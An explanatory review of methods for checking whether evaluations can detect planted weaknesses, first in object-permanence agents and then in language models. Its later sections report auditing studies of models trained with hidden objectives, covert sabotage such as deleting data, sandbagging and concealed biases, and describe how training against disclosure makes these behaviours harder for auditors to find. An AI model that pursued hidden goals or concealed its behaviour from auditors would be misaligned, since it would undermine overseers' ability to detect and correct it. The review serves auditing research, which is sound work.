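| 15 | No object permanence | No specific weakness | 0.026 | 0.007 |

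Forecasts were better for agent 23 than for any other agent in the study because platforms happened to mark the tasks it fails. Team B named agent 12's weakness exactly, but its forecasts for that agent were hardly better than the average. Forecast scores can also hide errors about the fraudsters. A forecaster who was certain that agent 15 would pass all 36 chick tests, and was wrong every time, would lose only 0.016.

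The held-out instances were also a random fifth of the same selection. Burden and colleagues expect that removing the easy instances would not reduce the layout's accuracy but would make the average success rate badly calibrated. This is plausible for an agent like agent 6, but for agent 23 it would depend on whether platforms still marked the same tasks. Holding out a whole task family would be a harder test.

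### Parameter recovery and model recovery

Researchers who model human behaviour have used similar checks for longer. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, describes one called parameter recovery. The researcher chooses values for a model's parameters, simulates a participant's choices with the model, and then fits the same model to those choices to see whether the original values come back. Over many repetitions, the true and recovered values should correlate strongly, with no systematic bias. For example, *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 for the two parameters of its best model, from 200 simulated datasets.

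The guide also recommends checking whether the recovered parameters correlate with one another when the true ones don't. If they do, the model is trading one off against the other, as Team B's model apparently did with agent 17's memory and object permanence.

Parameter recovery is an easier test than the one Team B faced, because the researcher fits the same model that generated the simulated data. The guide calls this a best-case scenario. Team A wrote its profiles without using Team B's formulas, so Team B had to fit its layout to agents that it didn't match exactly. The easier test would still have been a useful first step. Team B could have used its own layout to simulate an agent with a memory of 2.7 seconds and full object permanence, and then fitted the layout to the results. If the estimate of object permanence had been too low, the battery couldn't separate the two abilities even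 with the right formulas. With a correct estimate, the more likely cause of the error would be the mismatch between Team A's rule and the layout's curves.

Recovery can differ greatly between parameters of the same model. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) models how consistently an agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. In 50 simulated runs, the 90% intervals for this consistency contained the true value 45 times, as expected. But estimates of the agent's beliefs and values remained imprecise, because a change in one can offset a change in the other and leave the choices almost the same.

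Model recovery asks a question closer to naming the weakness. The researcher simulates data from several models, fits all of them to each dataset and records which fits best. A confusion matrix shows the results, with a row for each true model and a column for each verdict. The same layout works for Team B's verdicts on object permanence:

| Planted object permanence | Verdict: yes | Verdict: maybe | Verdict: low confidence | Verdict: no | Agents |
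|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Yes or maybe (17 and 18) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| In some task families only | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| No, or no evidence | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| All agents | 11 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 30 |

Each row shows how Team B judged one kind of agent. The team never denied object permanence to an agent that fully had it. But an evaluator of a real agent knows only the verdict, and so needs the columns, which show what kinds of agent received each verdict. Of the 11 agents that received a "yes", eight had object permanence, two were fraudsters and one had it only in some families.

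*Ten simple rules* calls the second reading an inversion matrix and shows how the two readings can differ. In simulations with five models of how people choose between two slot machines, the fitting procedure always correctly identified data from a model that responds at random. But when random responding was the best fit, there was only a 54% chance that it had produced the data, because it was often the best fit to data from other models too. The procedure correctly identified data from the most complex model only 30% of the time, but when that model was the best fit, there was a 97% chance that it had produced the data.

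These percentages assume that all five models are equally common. Team B's rate of eight correct "yes" verdicts out of 11 likewise depends on how many fraudsters Team A planted. If Team A had planted 11 instead of two, and Team B had accepted them all, only eight of Team B's 20 "yes" verdicts would have been right. Nobody knows how common such shortcuts are among trained agents, so the reliability of a "yes" in this study doesn't carry over to them.

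### Simulation-based calibration

Each of the 30 agents produced one record, and one record can be misleading. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* that a correct analysis will sometimes give an estimate far from the true value because the simulated data were unusual. They also explain that a faulty analysis that greatly exaggerates its uncertainty will nearly always include the true value in its range, and so appear to succeed.

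Their solution is to repeat the exercise many times with true values drawn from the prior. For the layout, each round would go as follows:

1. Draw a complete capability profile from the prior, including, say, a memory of 3.1 seconds.
2. Use the layout to simulate a record for an agent with that profile.
3. Fit the layout to the record and take, for example, 999 samples of the estimated memory.
4. Count how many of the samples are below 3.1.

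If the computation is correct, every count from 0 to 999 is equally likely, so a histogram of the counts over many rounds should be flat. A hump in the middle means the estimates are too uncertain, peaks at both ends mean they are too confident, and a slope means they are biased.

A flat histogram shows that the software handles the model correctly but, as Talts and colleagues stress, not that the model suits the agents. The layout could pass this test and still have no way to represent agent 8's trouble with green walls, because the test simulates every agent from the layout's own formulas.

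The test can also miss problems within the model. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, point out that opposite biases in different parts of the prior can cancel out. An analysis that ignored the data and always returned the prior would also pass if one checked only the parameters. To catch this, they describe including a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the probability of the data under the model.

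A correct analysis can pass even when it reveals very little. Helzner ran 999 rounds and found flat histograms for beliefs and values as well as for consistency, although the data contained little information about beliefs or values. Team B's memory estimate for agent 2, which passes at random, is likewise correctly uncertain but useless for diagnosing a weakness.

Säilynoja and colleagues also propose a version that focuses on the case at hand. The evaluator draws true values from the estimates for the observed data rather than from the whole prior, simulates new data from each, and refits the model to the old and new data together. For agent 17, this would check whether the sampler works for agents with a memory of around 2.7 seconds. The check would still rely on the layout's formulas being correct, so it couldn't reveal that Team A had planted full object permanence.

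## Why some weaknesses are missed and how to expose them

Team B missed weaknesses for three reasons. The instances that could expose the fraudsters made up a tiny share of the battery. Agent 23's failures coincided with platforms, which had nothing to do with its planted weakness. The model had no term for colour, the feature that agents 7 and 8 react to. Running more instances in the same proportions would have fixed none of these problems.

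### A few diagnostic instances among thousands

A diagnostic instance is one on which two candidate profiles predict clearly different results. For the fraudsters, only the 36 chick tests can be diagnostic. Agent 15 goes to the reward's last visible location and fails only where that strategy fails. Its pass rate rounds to 99%, so it failed between 11 and 32 instances.

Agent 16 passes with a probability of 0.25 where the strategy fails and 0.95 everywhere else. Even if the strategy failed in all 36 tests, the agent's expected score would be only slightly lower than that of an agent that passes 95% of everything:

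36 × (0.95 − 0.25) / 2,188 ≈ 1.2 percentage points

An evaluator has no reason to consider a score of 93.8% low unless they already know that the agent passes 95% of the other tasks.

The individual results are far more informative. Agent 16 fails a diagnostic chick test with probability 0.75 and the honest agent with probability 0.05, so each failure favours the fraudster explanation by 15 to 1, and each pass favours the honest explanation by 3.8 to 1. If Agent 16 took five of these tests, the expected mix of passes and failures would favour the fraudster explanation by about 5,000 to 1.

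Team B therefore probably had enough diagnostic instances, but its model couldn't use them. The layout's demand on object permanence grows with the number of hiding places, and the chick tests have the fewest. They presumably have one alternative each, so a four-second wait gives a demand of only 4, compared with 44 on the largest grid. If the model estimated the fraudsters' object permanence low enough to explain why they fail the chick tests, it would also predict that they fail nearly every grid test, but they pass those. The model fitted the results best by giving both fraudsters an object permanence of 50, the same as the perfect agent's.

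Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tests more weight when an agent does well on the other families. This would draw attention to the right instances, but counting each result ten times would make 36 results look like 360, so the estimates would look too certain. The layout would also still treat these tests as easy.

A simpler remedy is to compare tests with controls separately in each family. Agent 16 would pass about 95% of the chick controls but only about 9 of the 36 tests if the strategy fails in all of them. Agent 15 would pass every control and between 4 and 25 of the tests. To check whether the blackout itself caused the failures, the designer could add instances where the lights go out but the reward is in plain view when they come back on.

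### Features that vary together

The cup tasks are the only object-permanence tasks that agent 23 passes and the only ones without platforms, so these tests can't distinguish a failure outside the cup family from a failure on platforms. Team B attributed the failures to platforms and weak object permanence.

The model's forecasts for agent 23 were nearly perfect. Their refinement was 0.000, so they completely separated the held-out passes from the failures. A developer might reasonably take this as confirmation and start training the agent to cross platforms, even though inability to cross platforms was not a weakness planted in this agent.

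Team B made similar mistakes about ramps. It estimated the ramp ability of agent 19, which passes only the basic and chick tasks, at 0.01 out of 1. It also reported that agent 14 had slight trouble with ramps, though this agent's planted weakness is confusing similar-looking hiding places. Burden and colleagues point out that such places are more common in the cup and grid tasks, which need ramps.

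They attribute the errors on the context-specific agents to the absence of task family from the layout. Adding it would probably have helped with agent 19, which fails 47% of instances. Ramps appear in only about 40%, so the agent must fail some instances that have no ramp. For agent 23, adding task family would have given the model two explanations that fit equally well, and its prior assumptions would have determined how much of the failure it attributed to each. Only new tasks, such as a cup task with a platform, could distinguish between them.

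### Features missing from the model

Burden and colleagues say that Team B left out some features, including the occluder's colour, because it either didn't realise they were present or didn't consider them a possible cause. Agent 8 fails when the occluder is strongly green, but Team B reported slight trouble with lava, and the researchers think this finding may have come from chance patterns in the simulated results. The layout's forecasts for this agent had a Brier score of 0.109, slightly worse than the average's 0.103. Someone who knew the colour rule could have expected about 0.05. For agent 7, which reacts to red, the layout and the average tied at 0.138.

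An evaluator can look for a feature missing from the model by grouping instances by each recorded feature, including those the model leaves out, and comparing forecasts with results in each group. For example, about 180 instances have a strongly green occluder. A model that ignores colour would forecast about 158 passes on them, but agent 8 would pass about 18. This check takes almost no effort, but it works only if somebody recorded the colour.

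If nobody did, running the agent twice on each instance can still show that something is missing. Agent 8 fails 12% of instances. If its failures were random, it would fail both runs on about 1.4% of instances, but under its actual rule it would fail both on about 7%. The evaluator could then look for what the instances the agent failed twice have in common. A trained agent that always acts the same way would repeat its first run exactly, so the two runs would have to differ in some minor detail, such as the starting position.

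### Checking which profiles the tasks can separate

Evaluators can find many of these problems before they run any agent. To do this, they need the features of each instance and a list of candidate profiles. The list should include rival explanations that nobody planted, such as "fails on platforms".

1. Calculate each profile's probability of passing each instance.
2. For each pair of profiles, calculate how strongly the results should favour the true one.
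3. List the pairs that the tasks separate weakly or not at all.
4. Add instances on which those pairs disagree.
5. Simulate results from each profile and fit the model to them, to check that it can use the evidence.

The second step has a standard formula, known to statisticians as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true profile passes an instance with probability *a* and the rival with probability *b*, then:

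expected evidence = sum over all instances of [a × log₁₀(a / b) + (1 − a) × log₁₀((1 − a) / (1 − b))]

The result is a power of ten, so a total of 2 means that the results should favour the true profile by about 100 to 1. For three of the planted profiles, the calculation gives:

| True profile | Rival explanation | Instances where they clearly disagree | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 16 (fraudster) | Passes 95% of everything | At most 36 | Up to 26 |
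| Agent 8 (green occluders) | Passes 88% of everything | About 180 | About 150 |
| Agent 24 (basic and cup tasks only) | Trouble with platforms | None | 0 |

The battery already contains overwhelming evidence about agents 8 and 16, so the evaluator should change how they analyse it. It contains no evidence about agent 24, so the designer has to change the tasks.

Agent 24 is the noisy version of agent 23, and Team B estimated its platform ability at 0.02 out of 1. The rival profile keeps the agent's two probabilities of passing but applies 0.75 to instances without platforms and 0.1 to instances with them. Judging by the forecasts for agent 23, platforms appear only in the grid and chick tasks, so *a* equals *b* on every instance and the sum is zero. Reweighting the instances or adding thousands more of the same kind would leave the sum at zero.

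Now suppose the designer puts a platform on the route in some cup tasks. Agent 24 still passes these with probability 0.75, but the rival passes with probability 0.1. Each pass favours the family explanation by 7.5 to 1, and each failure favours the platform explanation by 3.6 to 1. On average, each instance adds to the base-10 logarithm of the odds for the true explanation, by 0.52 if that is the family explanation and 0.41 if it is the platform explanation. Ten instances should therefore favour the true explanation by more than 10,000 to 1. The designer should also add platforms to some basic tasks, in case the agent fails the new cup tasks only because the combination is unfamiliar.

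Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, carried out related checks before using measurement layouts to profile six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. They had language models rate 19,535 benchmark questions on how much each one demands of 16 abilities. Many of these demands rose and fell together across the questions, so the researchers merged the abilities into eight groups. This avoids reporting differences between abilities that the questions can't separate, but evaluators then can't tell which ability within a group is weak.

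They next simulated 20 agents with known abilities and tried to recover those abilities. Their formula adds a constant to the abilities, so raising every ability while lowering the constant by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. The correlation between the agents' true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12 when they estimated a separate constant for each agent, but 0.98 when they used one constant for all the agents. Both methods recovered the agents' relative strengths equally well, with a correlation of 0.92.

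The improvement depends on the assumption that agents share a constant, which was true of the simulated agents but may not be true of real systems. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same model to simulate and to analyse the results, which is the usual limitation of parameter recovery. Even with the merged abilities, some real systems' profiles remain ambiguous. Object permanence had the lowest average of the eight scores, but it was also the hardest to separate from the rest. Its estimates were correlated with those of another ability, with a magnitude of 0.73, so the two partly traded off.

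### Profiles that differ only on untested families

The check covers only the tasks in the battery. If two profiles, A and B, give the same probability of passing for every tested instance, any set of results is equally probable under both, and Bayes' rule reduces to:

p(A | results) / p(B | results) = p(A) / p(B)

If two explanations of an agent's success predict the same results on every task tested, those results give the evaluator no reason to change which one they favour. For example, agents 1, 15, 23, 27 and 29 all pass every basic and cup task. If Team B had run only those tasks, it would have seen five perfect records. The grid tasks expose agents 23 and 29, and the chick tasks expose agents 15, 23 and 27. A fourth family might expose an agent that passes all three. A claim that an agent has object permanence "in general" therefore rests partly on the assumption that the agent handles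 untested families in the same way.

Burden and colleagues held out a random fifth of the instances, which doesn't test this assumption because the model was still fitted to the agent's results on other instances from each family. To test it, evaluators could fit the model to the basic tasks and two families, forecast the agent's results on the third, and repeat this with each family held out in turn. They should score tests and controls separately, because the many chick controls would otherwise outweigh the 36 chick tests.

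Agent 27 passes everything except the chick tasks. On the random held-out fifth, the model's forecasts for this agent had a Brier score of 0.084. If the chick family were held out instead, the model's data would contain only passes, so it would forecast more of them. The agent would fail every time, and the Brier score would be close to 1, the worst possible.

A better model could not solve this, because agent 1 would have exactly the same record and would pass. But a good method can produce forecasts that reflect the uncertainty. Suppose half the agents with a perfect record fail the new family. Forecasting a pass with certainty for all of them gives an average Brier score of 0.5, while forecasting a 0.5 probability of passing gives 0.25. To test for this overconfidence, the designer should plant pairs of agents that differ only on the held-out family, and the evaluators should commit to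 their forecasts before they see the results.

Holding out a family would still not expose the mistake about agent 23. The grid and chick tasks both have platforms, so a model that linked the failures in one to platforms would correctly predict failure in the other. At least one held-out family has to combine the features in a new way. O-PIAAGETS contains thousands of object-permanence tests that the study didn't use, so some suitable tasks may already exist.

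Zhou and colleagues did hold out whole tasks and whole benchmarks when they forecast language models' answers. On their accuracy scale, guessing scores 0.5:

| What the forecaster used | Random questions held out | Whole tasks held out | Whole benchmarks held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands of each question | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Text of the question, through a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
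| Numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

When random questions are held out, the first two forecasters tie and the third is close behind. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the third does slightly worse than guessing. A random split would have hidden most of the difference between them. Zhou and colleagues think the demand-based forecasts declined mainly because the training questions didn't cover enough combinations of demands. They expect better coverage to restore the accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

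### Seeding faults to test the tasks

Software engineers use a related method, mutation testing, to check whether their tests are good enough. They make small faulty changes to a program and run the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. If the tests reveal the fault, they "kill" the mutant. The share of mutants killed measures the quality of the tests. Applied to reinforcement learning, the method shows whether a set of tasks can reveal that something is wrong with an agent, before anyone tries to diagnose the problem.

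In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) seeded faults into the training of agents for two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). For each fault and learning algorithm, they trained 20 faulty agents and compared their rewards with those of 20 healthy ones. They repeated the comparison in several versions of each task, changing the masses of the cart and pole in CartPole, and the gravity and the power of the side engines in LunarLander.

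Some faults were obvious. One, which stopped the agent's record of its surroundings from updating during training, showed up in every version of both tasks. Random noise in the reward was much harder to find. In LunarLander, it showed up in one of eight versions for agents trained with PPO and in none of nine for each of two other algorithms. A third fault, a change to the function inside the network's units, showed up in four of the eight versions for PPO. All four had weaker gravity than the original task, so an evaluator who tested only with stronger gravity would have missed the fault.

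The detection rate also depends on how evaluators define detection. Tambon and colleagues tried a second statistical criterion, under which a fault counts as detected if faulty agents differ from healthy ones by more than healthy agents differ among themselves. This criterion detected the noisy reward in three or four versions of LunarLander for each algorithm. Some faults may also go undetected because they cause no weakness, as when an agent learns to land well despite a noisy reward.

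In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) discarded faults that made no detectable difference even on the starting conditions used in training, as well as faults so severe that the agent failed more than 90% of the conditions its fault-free counterpart passed. They kept the mildest remaining version of each fault. The faults included training for too short a time and giving future rewards the wrong weight.

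They then compared two sets of tests. The easy set was the 50 of 200 random starting conditions that the healthy agent handled most easily. For the hard set, they trained a network to predict where each faulty agent would fail and used it to choose 100 conditions. The table gives the average share of faulty agents that did significantly worse than their healthy counterparts. The last two columns give the share of Tambon and colleagues' faults that the same kinds of test detected, by that team's criterion.

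| Task and learning algorithm | Thomas: easy tests | Thomas: hard tests | Tambon: easy tests | Tambon: hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 66% | 71% | 90% | 90% |
| CartPole, PPO | 45% | 55% | 92% | 92% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 8% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 31% | 77% | 100% | 82% |
| Parking a car, SAC | 20% | 95% | – | – |
| Parking a car, TQC | 3% | 53% | – | – |
| Controlling a humanoid robot, SAC | 0% | 17% | – | – |
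| Controlling a humanoid robot, TQC | 5% | 10% | – | – |

Outside CartPole, the easy tests missed most of the faults that Thomas and colleagues planted. The hard tests did better, which may be partly because there were more of them, since 100 results can reveal a smaller drop in performance than 50. But even the hard tests found few of the faults in the humanoid robot. Most of Tambon and colleagues' faults were easy to detect with either set of tests, so they showed little difference between the two.

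Including every feature in a battery isn't enough either. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), which applies the method to systems of several language-model agents working together, reports that tests can exercise most of a system's agents, tools and connections and still detect few of its faults. Similarly, the object-permanence battery includes platforms and cups but never combines them.

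Two faults can also be harder to find than one. Software testers often assume that tests that catch all the simple faults will catch most of the complex ones. Tambon and colleagues trained agents with pairs of faults and counted how many versions of the task revealed each pair. By their reward criterion, 6 of the 12 pairs showed up in fewer versions than the two faults did between them when planted separately, and by the second criterion, 16 of 23 did. An evaluation method that finds each weakness when it is planted alone may therefore miss some of them in an agent that has several.

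Mutation testing would have given a useful warning about the fraudsters. Suppose an evaluator compares agent 16 with a twin that passes 95% of every type of test. Over all 2,188 instances, the expected difference is at most 1.2 percentage points, which more often than not would not be statistically significant. On the 36 chick tests alone, the twin should pass about 34 and agent 16 as few as 9, a clear difference. But agent 23 would fail about half the battery, so mutation testing would count it as detected even though Team B got its weakness wrong. Tests used for diagnosis therefore have to distinguish faulty agents from one another as well as from healthy ones.

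## Planting behaviours in language models to test auditors

Researchers also run this kind of test with language models. They train a model to have a specific behaviour, then ask auditors who haven't been told about the behaviour to find it. They call the trained model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of other species.

Researchers usually plant something the model does or aims for, such as flattering its users, rather than an ability it lacks. This makes the auditor's job more open-ended. Team B had 2,188 recorded results and had to work out which features were associated with failure. An auditor of a language model starts with no results, so they have to think of prompts that would bring out the behaviour, then recognise it among everything else the model does.

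### Blind audits

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early exercise of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The techniques included checking which of the network's internal features became active, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues report in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026).

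Three successes out of four are a weak basis for a detection rate. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval from 30% to 95%, and all four teams studied the same model, so the result provides little evidence about other behaviours. The teams couldn't try again because they now knew the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, AI investigators did the audit instead, and it could be repeated because each one started with no memory of earlier attempts. They found the hidden objective 13% of the time, or 42% when a further program combined the findings of many investigators. Reading the network's internals and searching its training data were key to success. However, the researchers had developed the investigator on the same model, so it might do worse on a new one.

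The Marks exercise included no harmless models, so it couldn't reveal false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models to sort. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and the other two were benign. A human working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, but the automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur. It had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, then lost them when it summarised thousands of transcripts, much as agent 16's few informative failures disappear in its overall pass rate. The test was also easy, because none of the saboteurs had learned to hide what they were doing.

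*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game in which the planted behaviour looked like a missing ability and some models were harmless decoys. The auditors classified one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could also train the models.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, because a handful is too few to tell which auditing tools work in general. They trained each one from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary answers, while others depend on context. For example, one version of PRISM-4 gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses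 policy.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They report that many of the resulting models disclosed their behaviour, with those trained on conversations doing so on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%. Further training, in a weaker or a stronger form, made these disclosures much rarer. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two training methods and two forms of further training gave 56 models, all of which still showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

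The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten candidate behaviours, and a language-model judge counted the run as a success if any of them matched the planted one. It audited each target model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

This scoring is generous. Team B would have done much better if it could have listed ten possible weaknesses for each agent and received full marks for one correct entry. The nine wrong guesses cost the investigator nothing, and every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the success rates give no idea how often the investigator would accuse a clean one. They are more useful for comparing tools:

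| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three sampling tools: write the start of the model's answer, have it write the user's messages, or have it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Replies generated while pushing the network's internal activity towards "honesty" | 22.3% |
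| The first sampling tool, with a second model writing a batch of prompts | 51.6% |
| The second sampling tool, with a batch of prompts | 53.2% |
| The third sampling tool, with a batch of prompts | 58.0% |

The last three tools do the same thing as the plain versions in the second row, except that a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and runs them all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator, left to itself, never used it. A tool's success rate therefore depends partly on how well the investigator uses it, and a low rate may mean only that the investigator didn't know how to use the tool.

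Extra evidence could also mislead the investigator. The "honesty" replies often described misconduct that the model didn't engage in, and the investigator then looked for it. In another case, a PRISM-4 model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The automated summaries described this correctly, but the investigator misread it as telling users what they want to hear. Team B similarly had the right evidence about agent 23 but explained it wrongly.

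The other four tools read or altered the network's internal activity. They include the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and the logit lens, which converts activity partway through the network into the words it makes most likely. On the easiest group of models, the success rate averaged 46.9% across all five internal tools, including the "honesty" one, compared with 40.2% for chat alone.

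The models in that easiest group were trained on documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. The investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of these models, averaged across tools. The average was 22.2% for models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure. On this second group, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

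The success of the best tool, batch text completion, depended heavily on how the models were trained. It found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when it continues plain text, so the tool was probably recovering the training material as much as detecting the behaviour.

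Similarly, the model that favours Anthropic researchers shows this behaviour only when the user claims to work at Anthropic, which the investigator rarely tried. When the investigator had the model write user messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, because users like that had appeared in the training data. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another. A behaviour that didn't come from training on such data might leave no clue of this kind.

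### The same behaviour from different training

The 56 models also differ in how strongly they show their behaviours, which could explain part of the difference between routes. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of the variation in strength. They planted three harmless quirks in two models of about a billion parameters each: a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military comes up. They trained each quirk with seven methods, adjusting the amount of training until the quirk appeared about equally often across methods. With a few exceptions among the cake models, the rates within each family were within six percentage points of a reference model's. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

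Even so, the tools' success varied widely between methods of planting the quirk. In one method, the researchers worked the quirk into the data of an ordinary training stage instead of adding it afterwards, which is closer to how a real model might develop one. Models trained this way were among the hardest to diagnose with activation oracles. Otherwise, the ranking of methods changed with the quirk and often differed between the two base models.

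The largest drop came from distillation, an extra step in which a clean "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" that already has the quirk. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in their students. The rate was 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student picks up the quirk without the unnatural style of the text used to plant it.

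These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order barely changed the results, though the tools already did poorly on that quirk, which left less room for variation. A more serious limit is that the quirks are simple and the models tiny by current standards. But the practical lesson agrees with AuditBench's, which is that a tool's success rate on models made with one recipe does not predict its success rate on models made with another, even when the behaviour and its frequency are the same.

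### Changes that nobody planted

Training may alter more than the designer intended, as happened in *AuditBench*. After the first round of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. In 20.3% of them, the model had continued past the end of its answer and invented the user's reply. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger training against disclosure. A bug in the data for that training had caused the behaviour by putting a user's message in place of the assistant's answer in an average of 11.2% of the examples. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives.

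An investigator who had reported the invented replies would have described the faulty models correctly but received no credit. The researchers found the bug only because it was common and easy to recognise. In their checks, three retrained models kept 95.4% of the original's ability to follow instructions. The researchers also found models making up facts they couldn't know, such as PRISM-4's number of parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues say these checks can't rule out subtler changes.

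Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, reports broader problems with model organisms. The team tested three public collections, including a smaller set of AuditBench models based on Qwen 3 14B. Most models kept their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but followed instructions less well than the models they came from. Nearly all also became less consistent in their preferences when choosing between outcomes. One AuditBench model used its reasoning section properly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

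The replies to the post weaken some of this evidence. An AuditBench author said the team had trained the Qwen models in a format without reasoning and had based its main results on Llama. Another commenter argued that a model that has learned to be poetic or humorous should be expected to follow instructions less well, and that measuring how well models predict web text, as the post did, is a poor test of chat models. This commenter thought the preference result might be real and agreed that the planted quirks were too conspicuous for a test of auditors.

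Neither reply addresses the post's most damaging finding, that the models leaked training text. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen models trained on documents, without telling the models that they were PRISM-4, but 15.2% of the completions still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as established fact. That works out at about three in every 100 completions stating the behaviour that auditors are meant to find.

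The Llama models may leak less, but the success of batch text completion on them suggests that they leak too. A third reply came from researchers who had found similar leakage in many other public model organisms. They had built a tool that ranks completions by how much more probable they are under the altered model than under a trusted one, and they reported that an auditor using it detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average. No tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison did as well. But the researchers pointed out that a future deceptive model wouldn't have this leakage, so a high score on AuditBench could give a false impression of how well the tool would work on one.

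### Criteria for a good model organism

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, turn these worries into criteria. A model organism should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep the general abilities of the model it came from, and remain natural in its outputs and internal activity. The first criterion resembles the designer's check that a planted weakness is present, and the other two cover side effects. Wang and colleagues propose a measure for each part:

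| Criterion | Measure | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is present | How often it appears with its trigger and without it | Often with, rarely without |
| General ability: knowledge | Score on MMLU, and on tests of the relevant field | Same as the original model |
| General ability: conversation | Score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades chat answers | Same as the original model |
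| Natural reasoning | How often a judge can tell its worked solutions to school maths problems from the original's | 50%, the same as guessing |
| Natural internals | Share of relevant words when researchers decode the average difference in internal activity between the two models on unrelated text | 0% |

They then looked at which of these 11 earlier works had reported. All 11 gave the rate of the planted behaviour, and few went much further:

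| Measure | Reported | Partly reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of the behaviour | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Conversation | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Natural reasoning | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Natural internals | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The three works credited with only the first measure are the Marks exercise, *AuditBench* and *The Model Organism Lottery*. This slightly understates the checks in the last two, since Sheshadri and colleagues tested instruction-following in three models and Szablewski and colleagues tested some of theirs for coherence. Still, users of these collections cannot look up how much general ability each model lost.

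The omission matters because models that match on the planted behaviour can differ greatly in other ways. Wang and colleagues compared two of the cake models that each showed their quirk 71% of the time, and found that one chatted normally while the other repeated itself. Szablewski and colleagues matched their models on how often the quirk appeared but not on this kind of damage, so damage could explain some of the variation they found between training methods.

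Audits may reveal either more or less about a planted behaviour in models whose other abilities have been damaged. Wang and colleagues re-tested 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They also planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in a model that answers medical questions, and audited 163 versions. For the racial bias, a tool that reads internal activity revealed more in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For the bias about women, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40). Because the direction of the correlation varies, an evaluator can't correct for damage with a simple rule. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, these are correlations, and they don't establish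 that the damage caused the differences.

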